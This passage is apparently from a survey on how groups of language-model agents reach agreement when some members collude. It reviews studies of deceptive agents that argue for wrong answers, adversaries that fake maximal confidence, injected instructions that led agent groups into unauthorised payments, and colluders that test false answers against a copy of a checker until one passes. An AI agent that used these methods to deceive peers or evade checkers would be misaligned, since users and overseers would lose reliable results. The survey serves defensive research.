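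LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a measure of this weakness in 2013, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language models. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents that don't overlap, at least one agent in either group has at least $r$ neighbours outside its own group. In the example, every agent has exactly one neighbour outside its group, so the network is 1-robust but not 2-robust. Adding a second link from each agent to the other group makes the network 2-robust. Each agent then receives two dissenting messages and can't discard both.

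In general, if every agent discards up to $F$ messages, the network should be $(F+1)$-robust. Lee and colleagues show that information from at least one agent can then still reach all the others, and their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, relies on this. Adding links to make the network this robust gives each agent more text to read in every round.

The colluders' positions matter too. The protocol assumes that no honest agent has more than $F$ Byzantine neighbours. Suppose that two partners in the original network of eight collude, one in each group. Each of the six honest agents then has one colluding neighbour. If both colluders are in the same group, the two honest agents there each have two colluding neighbours out of four, and discarding one message no longer protects them.

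A large network can therefore tolerate many colluders if they are far apart, but a few in the right places can defeat it. In the extreme case, two groups communicate only through one agent, and an attacker who controls that agent can permanently prevent the groups from agreeing. If outsiders can choose where they join, the designer should expect colluders to pick the places where they can do the most damage.

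The theory is less complete for vectors. *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition on the network, but the sufficient one is stricter when vectors have more than one entry.

### Leaders

Many practical systems appoint a leader to propose a result for the others to confirm, so that the agents don't all have to exchange everything with each other. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in a system called Trusted MultiLLMN. The model that receives the user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the others. Each of them writes its own answer and votes against the leader's if it considers its own better. If the votes in favour carry more than two thirds of the total weight, the leader asks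 for a second confirmation and records the result on a blockchain, a shared record that every participant keeps a copy of.

With ten equally weighted models, the leader needs seven votes, including its own. If three followers collude and always vote against an honest leader, the leader needs the support of all six honest followers. If each supports it 90% of the time, independently of the others, the group reaches a result only 53% of the time. A dishonest leader with two allies needs to deceive four of seven honest followers. If each independently has a 30% chance of being deceived, the leader succeeds 13% of the time.

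The weights can make a dishonest leader more dangerous. Each leader sets the other models' weights from its own assessment of their quality and trustworthiness. The proof that the system can't approve conflicting results assumes that Byzantine models hold at most a third of the weight. A dishonest leader could break that assumption by giving itself and two allies a quarter each. If the other models detect a malicious leader, the system advises the user to ask a model on a different device, but this doesn't help if the deception goes unnoticed. Lee and colleagues add that several dishonest leaders in a row would force repeated re-elections, which add substantial overhead.

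Luo and colleagues report better security than three older protocols, but they define security as the probability that a leader's answer wins enough votes. This measures liveness rather than validity, since a false answer that wins approval would count as a success. They also drew the models' trust values from assumed distributions instead of measuring them. Only five of the ten models voted in the simulations, so two colluders among those five could block every result if their votes had equal weight.

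BlockAgents, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, also uses a blockchain to protect groups of language models. According to Luo and colleagues, it kept the loss of accuracy from poisoning attacks below 3% and the success rate of backdoor attacks below 5%.

### Can language models agree on a number?

The thresholds above assume that honest participants follow the protocol exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested language models that have to reach agreement by talking. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposes a number, explains its choice to everyone and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

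Berdoz and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. It is invalid if the agents stop without meeting this condition. If time runs out, there is no agreement.

The first 600 games included no Byzantine agents. They used groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents and two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% ended in valid agreement.

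| Condition, no Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions mention possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions don't mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The task is trivial for a computer program. If every agent adopted the lowest number proposed in the first round, every group would agree immediately, so the failures come from how the models carried out the task. Warning the models about possible attackers made agreement less likely, so a defence that relies on suspicion can reduce liveness even when there are no attackers.

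Berdoz and colleagues then placed one to four Byzantine agents beside eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games in each configuration. Byzantine agents made up one ninth to one third of the group. A single one was enough to make agreement collapse, even though the Byzantine agents couldn't send different messages to different recipients, the ability that leads to the one-third limit. Nearly all failures were timeouts, and invalid agreement remained rare.

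The stopping rule explains part of this. If the Byzantine agents always vote to continue, stopping takes six of the eight honest votes when there is one Byzantine agent and seven when there are two. With three or four, it takes all eight, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the group from stopping. The instructions may have encouraged hesitation. They told honest agents that all agents had to propose the same number to win, but elsewhere required this only of the honest ones. An agent that took the first statement literally would wait for the Byzantine agents to agree, which they had no reason to do.

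The attackers' instructions also favoured timeouts, because Berdoz and colleagues told the attackers to prevent agreement and said they would win if time ran out. The results show that blocking such a group is easy. With only one attack strategy tested, the experiment doesn't show whether steering the group towards a chosen number is hard, or how many colluders an attacker with a different goal would need.

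Both models are also small by current standards. The larger one reached valid agreement about four times as often as the smaller one, so these rates may be a poor guide for frontier models.

A designer can avoid much of the problem by leaving agreement to ordinary software. The language models write the answers, and a program on each agent's machine exchanges them, checks signatures and applies the rule. The proved thresholds then hold regardless of what the answers contain, because an honest agent's program follows the protocol even when its language model is wrong.

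## How does discussion change the number needed?

Breakdown points assume that an attacker who corrupts some inputs leaves the others unchanged. That is true when agents answer separately, but in a discussion they read one another's messages before giving their final answers. Colluders can then persuade honest agents, and each persuaded agent supports the attacker's answer even though the attacker doesn't control that agent.

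### A model of persuasion

Suppose that all honest agents start with the right answer, that a fraction $\varepsilon = b/n$ of the group colludes, and that the colluders win over a share $s$ of the honest agents before the group votes. (Here $s$ is not the success level used earlier to define the measured breakdown point.) The wrong answer then gets a share $\varepsilon + s(1-\varepsilon)$ of the votes, which reaches one half when

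$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1/2 - s}{1 - s}.$$

Colluders need to make up 37.5% of the group if they persuade 20% of the honest agents, and 29% if they persuade 30%. If they can persuade half, a single colluder may be enough. These figures come from the earlier formula for a vote between two options, with persuaded agents in place of mistaken ones.

In a group of ten with three colluders, the right answer starts ahead seven to three. If the colluders persuade two of the other agents, the vote is tied, and if they persuade a third, they win six to four.

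The model treats $s$ as fixed, but more colluders will usually persuade a larger share of the honest agents. If that share equals the colluders' share of the group, the threshold is 29%. The model also doesn't account for correlated responses: honest agents running the same language model may all switch or all stand firm. A single colluder whose arguments work on 20% of questions would then decide those questions, although the model gives a threshold of 37.5% for an average $s$ of 0.2.

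Repeated rounds give colluders more chances. If they win over 10% of the remaining honest agents in each round, $s$ is 0.41 after five rounds and the threshold falls to 15%. But honest agents can also correct one another, and some of them may have been wrong to begin with. Suppose that in each round an honest agent with the right answer abandons it with probability $h$, and one with a wrong answer adopts the right one with probability $c$. After many rounds, the share of honest agents that are right settles at $c/(c+h)$. With two options, the threshold is then

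$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{h}{c}\right).$$

If correction is three times as likely as corruption, colluders must make up a third of the group, but almost none are needed if the two are equally likely.

Discussion makes honest agents more accurate only if $c/h$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is their initial accuracy. Correction has to be 1.5 times as likely as corruption when $p$ is 0.6, 4 times when it is 0.8 and 19 times when it is 0.95, because more accurate agents have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. Both rates depend on the models, the task and the colluders, so they have to be measured in experiments.

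### One faulty agent in a team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems of two to five agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged texts.

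Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat ones, where all agents talk to one another. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others that discuss the task. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but they still rank as the most resilient.

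The faulty agent's share of the group doesn't explain this ranking. In one linear system, only 20% of the five agents were faulty, but the faulty one was the engineer who wrote the code. In the hierarchical systems, the higher-level agent could compare several versions of the answer. Faults also did more damage in agents that assigned work than in agents that carried it out.

Some errors prompted the other agents to look more closely. In one case, an agent noticed a bug the experimenters had inserted and asked for a correction. The rewrite also removed an older bug that nobody had mentioned. But when a faulty line carried a comment saying the bug had been corrected, the reviewing agent accepted the line. Logic errors did more damage than syntax errors, which are easier to spot.

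Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies: telling every agent to challenge the messages it receives, and adding an inspector that checks and corrects all messages. In a linear system of three agents, a faulty coder reduced the share of programs that worked from 76.2% to 43.3%, and using both remedies raised it to 75.0%. This recovery depends on an honest inspector, because a colluding one could rewrite everything the agents tell one another.

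### One deceptive agent in a layered system

In a mixture of agents, one layer of models writes answers, the next layer reads them and writes improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines these into a single answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a mixture with layers of three, three and one models on 500 difficult reading questions with four options. The honest models in the first two layers had the text and knew the right answer. The aggregator relied on their arguments because it had neither the text nor the answer.

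Deceptive agents were either promoters, which argued for a wrong answer, or opposers, which also argued against the right one. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator.

| Deceptive agents among seven | Promoters | Opposers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 96% | 88% |
| 3 | 79% | 39% |
| 4 | 62% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 8% |

Without any advisers, the aggregator was right 46% of the time, so the advice it got with three opposers was worse than none. Two of the opposers were in the first layer and one was in the second. If the second layer had voted, the right answer would have won by two to one, because both honest agents there knew it. The opposers won because the aggregator weighed arguments instead of counting votes, and because the honest agents' arguments came out of a discussion that already contained false claims.

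The colluders' positions also mattered. Three opposers in the first layer reduced accuracy to 23%, but three in the second layer reduced it only to 64%, because reading honest answers weakened their deception. When Wolf and colleagues hid those answers from the deceptive agents, the agents did more damage the closer they were to the aggregator.

In the worst case, one opposer among seven agents lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. With this one colluder, the system was wrong on more than half the questions, so its measured breakdown point was 14%. In this case, each adviser saw only part of the text, the aggregator was Mixtral-8x22B, and the opposer was in the second layer and ignored what the others had written. Removing the opposer's message raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, even though the group also lost that agent's part of the text.

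A simple filter raised accuracy to 82%. It grouped the three second-layer messages by their embeddings and discarded the smaller group. But if two colluders in that layer sent similar messages, the filter would probably discard the honest agent's message.

### Are two colluders worse than one?

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Accuracy was 98.2% without an attack, 78.6% with one compromised agent and 81.7% with two coordinated ones. The pair may have done less damage because they introduced fewer false claims, 2,185 in total compared with 2,720 from the single agent.

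A third attack corrupted the component that checks claims. It introduced 3,140 false claims and reduced accuracy to 75.0%. In all three attacks, accuracy fell by 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points for every thousand false claims. Three attacks are too few to establish a rule, but the drop in accuracy followed the number of false claims more closely than the number of colluders.

Agents that say more have more influence in a discussion, unlike in a vote, where every agent has equal weight. A designer who relies on a threshold for the number of colluders should therefore also limit how much each agent can write.

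*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also seems to suggest that colluders are less dangerous than a single attacker. The benchmark tested ten models in systems of four tool-using agents, with 50 cases for each kind of attack. In three arrangements of the agents, attacks by a single Byzantine agent succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks by colluding agents succeeded in at most 16% of cases, except with one combination of model and arrangement, where they succeeded in 34%.

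However, the Byzantine agent only had to disrupt the work with wrong or meaningless output, while the colluders had to complete a harmful task together. In several cases one colluder finished its part but the other failed, which counted as a failed attack. The low success rate shows that joint actions are hard to complete, but it is weak evidence about whether two agents persuade a group better than one.

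### Minorities that overturn a convention

Agents sometimes have to settle questions that have no right answer, such as which name to use for something. In these cases, colluders can change the group's choice by repeating their own.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few games. Populations of 24 agents settled on a common letter without central coordination.

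The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one of two letters and added committed agents that always chose the other. In most of the models, one letter was stronger, meaning that populations with no history tended to settle on it. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn agreement on each letter.

| Model | Population | To overturn the weaker letter | To overturn the stronger letter |
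|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Where the threshold is zero, the population abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Where it is 67%, even a committed majority of 60% would not have been enough, although it would have won a vote immediately. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. Each figure for Llama-3-70B comes from only three runs, and each of the others comes from ten.

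*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, calculated the threshold for switching between every pair of eight words. In a large population of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible however large the committed group was.

Attackers can also first move the population to a third word that is easier to replace. This indirect route made some otherwise impossible changes possible. Such routes are uncommon, and fewer than a tenth of those with one intermediate word required a smaller total commitment than the direct route. In one case, a group of Qwen agents briefly promoted an intermediate word and then switched to their real target. They succeeded with 14% of the population, while the direct attack needed 17%.

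The critical fraction therefore depends on the model, the current convention and the alternatives available. In small populations it may also vary considerably from run to run, so these percentages don't apply directly to a group of ten.

These experiments also leave out an honest agent's ability, on a factual question, to check the colluders' claims against what it knows. The agents earned points only for matching their partners, and both options were worth the same number of points. An honest agent therefore had no evidence to set against the committed minority and good reason to follow it.

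### When honest agents hold out

Honest agents can be very hard to persuade. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debates in which five agents propose answers, read one another's reasons and evidence, and revise. A separate model, the orchestrator, then reads the final responses and decides. With three colluders among the five, only 3.3% of the honest agents that started with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. If $s$ is 0.033, the threshold of a simple vote would be 48%, hardly lower than without discussion.

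Three colluders in a group of five would win any simple majority vote. In this test, they made the final answer wrong on only 28.3% of the tasks that the group had answered correctly without an attack. The orchestrator presumably gave more weight to the honest minority's reasons on most of the others.

Discussion was more dangerous when agents could act. In a set of office tasks, attackers hid instructions in files and emails, and groups took unauthorised actions 1.2 to 3 times as often as a single agent. One injected request to read a file led a group to make an unauthorised payment, which didn't happen with a single agent. One persuaded agent is enough to make an unauthorised payment, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if the group adopts it as its final decision. If each of five agents independently has a 5% chance of complying, there is a 23% chance that at least one will.

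Other debates have had much worse results. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Amayuelas and others in which one adversary among three agents reduced accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. The researchers ran debates among three agents on difficult mathematics problems and recorded how honest agents changed their answers after reading the others' first responses. Two of the agents always ran Llama-3.1-70B. The third was another Llama-3.1-70B agent, an honest gpt-oss-120b agent, or an adversarial gpt-oss-120b agent. The adversary chose a plausible wrong answer and argued for it confidently.

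| Third agent | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 1% | 11% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 27% | 15% | 71% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss | 4% | 40% | 22% |

Some of the agents that switched to a wrong answer were already wrong, so these figures are not exact values of $c$ and $h$. They still show that one agent can reverse the balance between correction and corruption. Three copies of Llama seldom corrected one another even without an adversary, probably because they tended to make the same mistakes.

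An honest agent from another model family also helped when a colluder was already present. With two honest Llamas and a Llama adversary, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 31% of the problems that all honest agents had initially solved. Replacing one of the honest Llamas with gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6%. Part of the improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b being better at mathematics, rather than from its being from a different family.

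GPT-4.1 resisted better on the same mathematics problems, where a GPT-4.1 adversary raised the rate only from 8.7% to 9.1%. But on scientific problems the adversary raised it from 0.4% to 7.3%, so a strong model can still be vulnerable on some tasks.

Most of these attackers followed written instructions and had no training in persuasion. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) describes a way to train a colluder. The colluder has a fixed answer and learns to write arguments that make other agents more likely to give it. The final vote counts only the honest agents, so the colluder can win only by persuading them. A low value of $s$ against an untrained attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a low value against a trained one.

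### Answering separately or debating first

Discussion helps most when honest agents can check what they are told. An agent that finds an error in code, a calculation or a quotation can show the others where it is. Wolf and colleagues' aggregator had no text to check, so it had to judge the advisers by how convincing they sounded. Honest agents also need to differ enough to notice one another's mistakes. Discussion offers no protection when there is no correct answer, as with conventions.

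Voting without discussion is safer when honest agents are usually right. Nilayam and colleagues had two honest Llamas debate one adversary. When both honest agents started with the right answer, a vote before the debate would always have chosen it, but after the debate it no longer had a majority on 31% of those problems. When the honest agents start out divided or wrong, debate can produce a right answer that a vote would miss.

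A designer can use voting for some questions and discussion for others, because debates usually begin with separate answers. The manager can count these first and open a discussion only if no answer has at least $n - f$ votes. In a group of ten with at most three colluders, seven votes would settle the question. If the seven honest agents agree, the colluders can't force a discussion or change the result. A wrong answer could reach seven votes only if at least four honest agents chose it, and it would then have won an ordinary vote too.

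This rule avoids more discussions when the honest agents are more accurate. If they err independently and all three colluders vote for a wrong answer, the right answer gets seven votes on 70% of questions when each honest agent is right 95% of the time, but on only 21% when each is right 80% of the time. The group has to discuss the remaining questions, on which at least one honest agent was wrong before the discussion began.

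The manager should also keep the first votes and compare them with the final ones. If an answer leads seven to three at first but loses four to six after discussion, three agents have changed their minds, and the manager can ask which calculation or piece of evidence persuaded them. A change without a checkable reason is a warning sign, but if the manager refuses to answer whenever this happens, colluding agents can easily stop it from answering.

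## Can a group survive when most of its members are dishonest?

When half or more of the agents collude, no aggregation rule can guarantee the right answer from the agents' messages alone. Suppose five of ten agents argue for answer A and five for answer B, and the colluding side writes what honest agents would write if its answer were right. The rule then receives the same messages whichever side is colluding. If it returns A with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ when A is the right answer and at most $1-q$ when B is. So in at least one of the two cases, it is right at most half the time.

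The accuracy that a rule can guarantee falls as the share of colluders grows. If only a fifth of the agents are honest, the colluders can form four camps of the same size as the honest one, each with its own answer. Any of the five camps could be the honest one, so no rule can guarantee being right more than a fifth of the time.

This argument assumes that colluders can defend a false answer as convincingly as honest agents defend the true one. They may be able to do this for a forecast, but not for the factors of a large number, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. The argument also assumes that the rule uses no other information about the agents. To survive a dishonest majority, a group therefore needs a way to check answers or independent evidence about whom to trust.

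### Six Byzantine agents in seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that a group can return the right answer even if six of its seven agents are Byzantine. Their method, the confidence-based rule CP-WBFT mentioned earlier, works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and gets a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with those of the agents it can communicate with, and adopts the answer of one that has a higher score.
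3. The group returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average score. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

The score comes either from the agents themselves or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while writing. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier to predict whether an answer is right, and its predictions were correct for 84% to 85% of mathematics answers.

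Each version was tested on ten school mathematics problems and ten safety questions, most of which sound dangerous but are harmless. With the classifier, the group returned the right answer every time, even when 14 of 15 agents were Byzantine. With self-reported confidence, when six of seven agents were Byzantine and all agents could communicate, the group was right on 90% of the mathematics problems and 30% of the safety questions.

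The Byzantine agents in these tests were weaker models that made mistakes but didn't coordinate their answers or lie about their confidence. The published prompts contain no instruction to deceive. In the tests of self-reported confidence, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the Byzantine agents and GPT-4o mini played the honest one. In the tests of the classifier, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 played these roles.

Zheng and colleagues also selected the questions to separate the stronger model from the weaker one. In the classifier tests, the agents' average accuracy before they communicated was 14.3%, or one in seven, as it would be if the honest agent were always right and the other six always wrong. The six ran the same model with little or no randomness, so they probably gave similar answers. Each test then amounts to comparing the confidence scores of a right answer and a wrong one ten times. Even if the ten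 questions had been a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level.

In the mathematics test with self-reported confidence, the initial accuracy of all seven agents averaged 70%, so the six weaker agents must have been right at least 65% of the time on average. If the honest agent was always right and the others erred independently, a plain majority vote would have been right on about 88% of problems, nearly as many as CP-WBFT.

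Zheng and colleagues compare their result with the one-third limit in distributed computing. That limit assumes attackers, so a test with well-meaning but weaker models can't show that a method exceeds it.

### One agent that claims to be certain

CP-WBFT lets one confident agent overrule six others. This helps when the confident agent is right, but it also lets a dishonest agent overrule the group by claiming to be confident. Lee and colleagues tested this with four GPT-5 agents, two GPT-4o agents and one adversary, all able to communicate with one another. On each of 30 commonsense questions, the adversary sent an old answer to a different question and reported a confidence of 1.

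The agents' average accuracy, including the adversary's, fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. The six honest agents ended up right on about 17% of questions. The GPT-5 agents had started at 85%. The honest agents adopted whichever answer came with the highest score, so the adversary didn't need a persuasive argument or even an answer that fitted the question.

One Byzantine agent in seven is well within the limit of one third, so CP-WBFT with self-reported confidence tolerates fewer attackers than the older protocols it seemed to surpass. The classifier removes this weakness only if a trusted party can read each agent's activations, because an attacker who runs a colluder on their own machine could send false activations. Wang and colleagues' optimised answers also defeated both versions of CP-WBFT.

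### Agents that score what they receive

Lee and colleagues' own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents say about their reliability. Each agent uses its own model to judge the messages it receives:

1. It answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1.
2. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores each answer it receives. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently before scoring.
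3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the $F$ lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

In the experiments, agents repeated the last three steps for six rounds. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents, including adversaries, before and after they communicated in a complete network. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The HMMT test had four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries. The other tests had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary.

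| Questions | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 69% → 14% | 70% → 70% |
| Mathematics, moderately hard | 53% → 42% | 54% → 54% |
| AIME 2025 | 62% → 0% | 61% → 59% |
| HMMT 2025 | 57% → 6% | 57% → 53% |

Self-Anchored Consensus clearly protects agents from this attack, but much of the protection comes from letting strong agents keep their own answers. In the HMMT test, the four honest agents were right on every problem before they communicated and on 93% afterwards, so they would have done better by ignoring the group. Weak agents gained more than strong ones when small Qwen models were tested on another set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 42% to 55% for the weak agents and from 68% to 72% for the strong ones.

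The protocol doesn't protect a group with a dishonest majority. Its theory requires the network to be $(F+1)$-robust, the connectivity condition described earlier. A complete network of $n$ agents is only $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust ($n/2$ rounded up), so $F$ can be at most 3 for seven agents and 4 for ten. Even if the outnumbered honest agents all kept their right answers, a user who received every agent's answer would still not know which ones to believe.

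Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Because these are the receiving agent's own scores, it can still keep a convincing false answer and discard a correct one. They warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and remain wrong. They tested only one attack, which used irrelevant answers that a capable model should easily reject. Their groups had seven or nine agents. Six rounds with seven agents require 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

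### Answers that anyone can check

If a trusted manager can check answers perfectly, one honest agent with the right answer is enough. The manager checks the answers one by one and returns the first that passes. Nine colluders among ten agents can delay it but can't make it accept a false answer. The group therefore succeeds whenever at least one honest agent finds the answer. If each honest agent finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others, the group succeeds on 80% of questions with one honest agent and 96% with two.

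Checking answers also helps groups without attackers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines many answers by the same Llama 3 model to a set of mathematics problems. A majority vote was right on only about 43% of the problems, but at least one answer was right on 98%, so a perfect checker would have found the right answers that the vote missed.

Formal proofs come closest to this ideal, because a computer can check every step. The manager still has to check that the proved statement matches the user's question, since colluders could submit a valid proof of a slightly different statement. Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an input nobody tried. The manager also needs to get the tests from someone it trusts. If a colluder writes them, a faulty program may pass them.

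Many questions people ask groups of agents have no such check. A legal summary can cite real cases and still misstate what they imply, and no one can verify a forecast until the outcome is known.

### How repeated attempts defeat a checker

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the group's accuracy even when nobody attacks it. Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $\phi$. Let $a = \tau p$ be the probability that an answer is both right and accepted, and $s = a + \phi(1-p)$ the probability that the checker accepts it at all. If the manager picks at random among the accepted answers, Iyengar proves that its chance of returning a right one after $N$ independent attempts is

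$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big).$$

More attempts raise this probability, but never above $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are right. If the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, the limit is 99% when half of all answers are right. It falls to 50% on a very hard question, where only 1% of answers are right.

An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves less trust. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the expected share of accepted answers that are wrong rises with the number of attempts needed. With the same 1% error rate, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong if one answer in ten passes, and about half are wrong if one in fifty passes. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers found more errors than language model judges did.

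Attackers can choose which answers to submit. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the checker, and each false answer has an independent 1% chance of passing. One attempt almost always fails, but 116 attempts produce at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{116} \approx 0.69.$$

Wang and colleagues' attack makes about this many attempts over its 15 rounds. It could do better than this calculation suggests because it learns from failures.

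Colluders can do much more damage if they test false answers on a copy of the checker. Suppose two of ten agents are honest and always right, and the manager picks at random among the answers that pass the checker. If each of the eight colluders submits one untested false answer, the group is right 97% of the time. If each colluder first makes 116 attempts on a copy of the checker and they share the results, they will almost certainly find a false answer that passes. All eight can submit that answer, and the group is then right only 20% of the time.

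The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. A checker could have a 1% error rate because it accepts every wrong answer to one question in a hundred and none to the others. An attacker would then need only one attempt on the vulnerable questions, and even 116 attempts would fail on the rest. The average error rate doesn't distinguish this checker from one that an attacker can defeat on most questions by trying repeatedly.

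Language model judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so an attacker who deceives one judge has a good chance of deceiving the rest. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right, if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar observed this on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

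A manager can make the search harder by limiting submissions and keeping some tests secret. With five independent attempts, the attacker in the example above succeeds 5% of the time. The manager should also look for contradictions among the answers that pass. If a question has only one right answer and two incompatible answers pass, the checker has accepted at least one wrong answer, and the manager can ask for a more thorough check instead of picking an answer at random.

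### Returning several answers

When nobody can check every answer, the group can return a short list instead of choosing one. Suppose at least three of ten agents are honest and give the same right answer. The manager returns every answer that has three or more supporters. The right answer is always on the list, and the seven colluders can add at most two false ones. In general, if at least $h$ of $n$ agents give the right answer, the list contains at most $n/h$ answers.

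*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach, called list-decodable learning, for numerical data of which only a fraction $\alpha$ is genuine. False data that resemble the genuine data can shift an estimate only slightly, and false data that differ more form a separate cluster, which can have its own entry on the list. For an average, one of the listed estimates is within about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the true value, ignoring constant and slowly growing factors, where $\sigma$ measures how much the genuine data vary. This holds even when $\alpha$ is below one half.

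The list reduces the work of whoever makes the final choice, but a person who reads three plausible legal summaries may still pick the colluders' version. The manager also has to know a lower limit on how many honest agents will be right. If it assumes at least three and only two are right, the right answer may not be on the list.

Charikar and colleagues also consider adding a few trusted data points. Choosing among $m$ candidates should take only about $\log m$ trusted points, because each useful point can rule out a share of the remaining candidates. For example, a manager with three candidate programs could run them on a few inputs with known outputs. Colluders can defeat this test with a program that fails only on rare inputs, which a small set of ordinary examples is unlikely to include.

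### A small amount of trusted data

Federated learning offers direct evidence that a little trusted data can compensate for a dishonest majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, let the server collect about 100 examples of its own. In each round, it uses them to calculate a reference update $g_0$, then combines the clients' updates $g_i$ as follows:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i w_i \,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big).$$

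The server ignores client updates that point away from its own update, $g_0$, and gives more weight to those that point in a similar direction. It also scales them all to the length of $g_0$, so no client gains influence by sending a very long vector. Every remaining update has a positive inner product with $g_0$, and so does their weighted average. Even if nearly all clients are malicious, they can't make the combined update point against $g_0$.

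In tests with attacks designed to defeat this rule, models trained about as well as they did without an attack when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues report that the method tolerated up to 90% malicious clients in one set of tests on handwritten digits. The clients still contributed useful information, since a model trained only on the server's 100 examples misread 21% of the same digits, compared with 5% for a model trained with the clients.

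The method depends on the trusted examples being representative. When 80% of them showed the same digit, an adaptive attack by only 20% of the clients raised the error to 90%, which is no better than guessing. With 40% showing the same digit, the error was 8%. *XFED* reports the same pattern in a dataset of purchases, where more biased trusted data lowered accuracy and made attacks more damaging.

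A manager of language model agents could write its own reference answer and favour answers similar to it, but similarity between texts is a poor guide to whether they agree on the detail that matters. Checking the agents' reliability on old questions with known answers will often be more practical.

### Credibility earned on past tasks

Past performance breaks the symmetry between two equally convincing camps. If the agents that defend A have usually been right before and those that defend B have usually been wrong, a manager has good reason to choose A. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a score that rises or falls after every task:

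$$C_{t} = C_{t-1}(1 + \eta\, c\, r).$$

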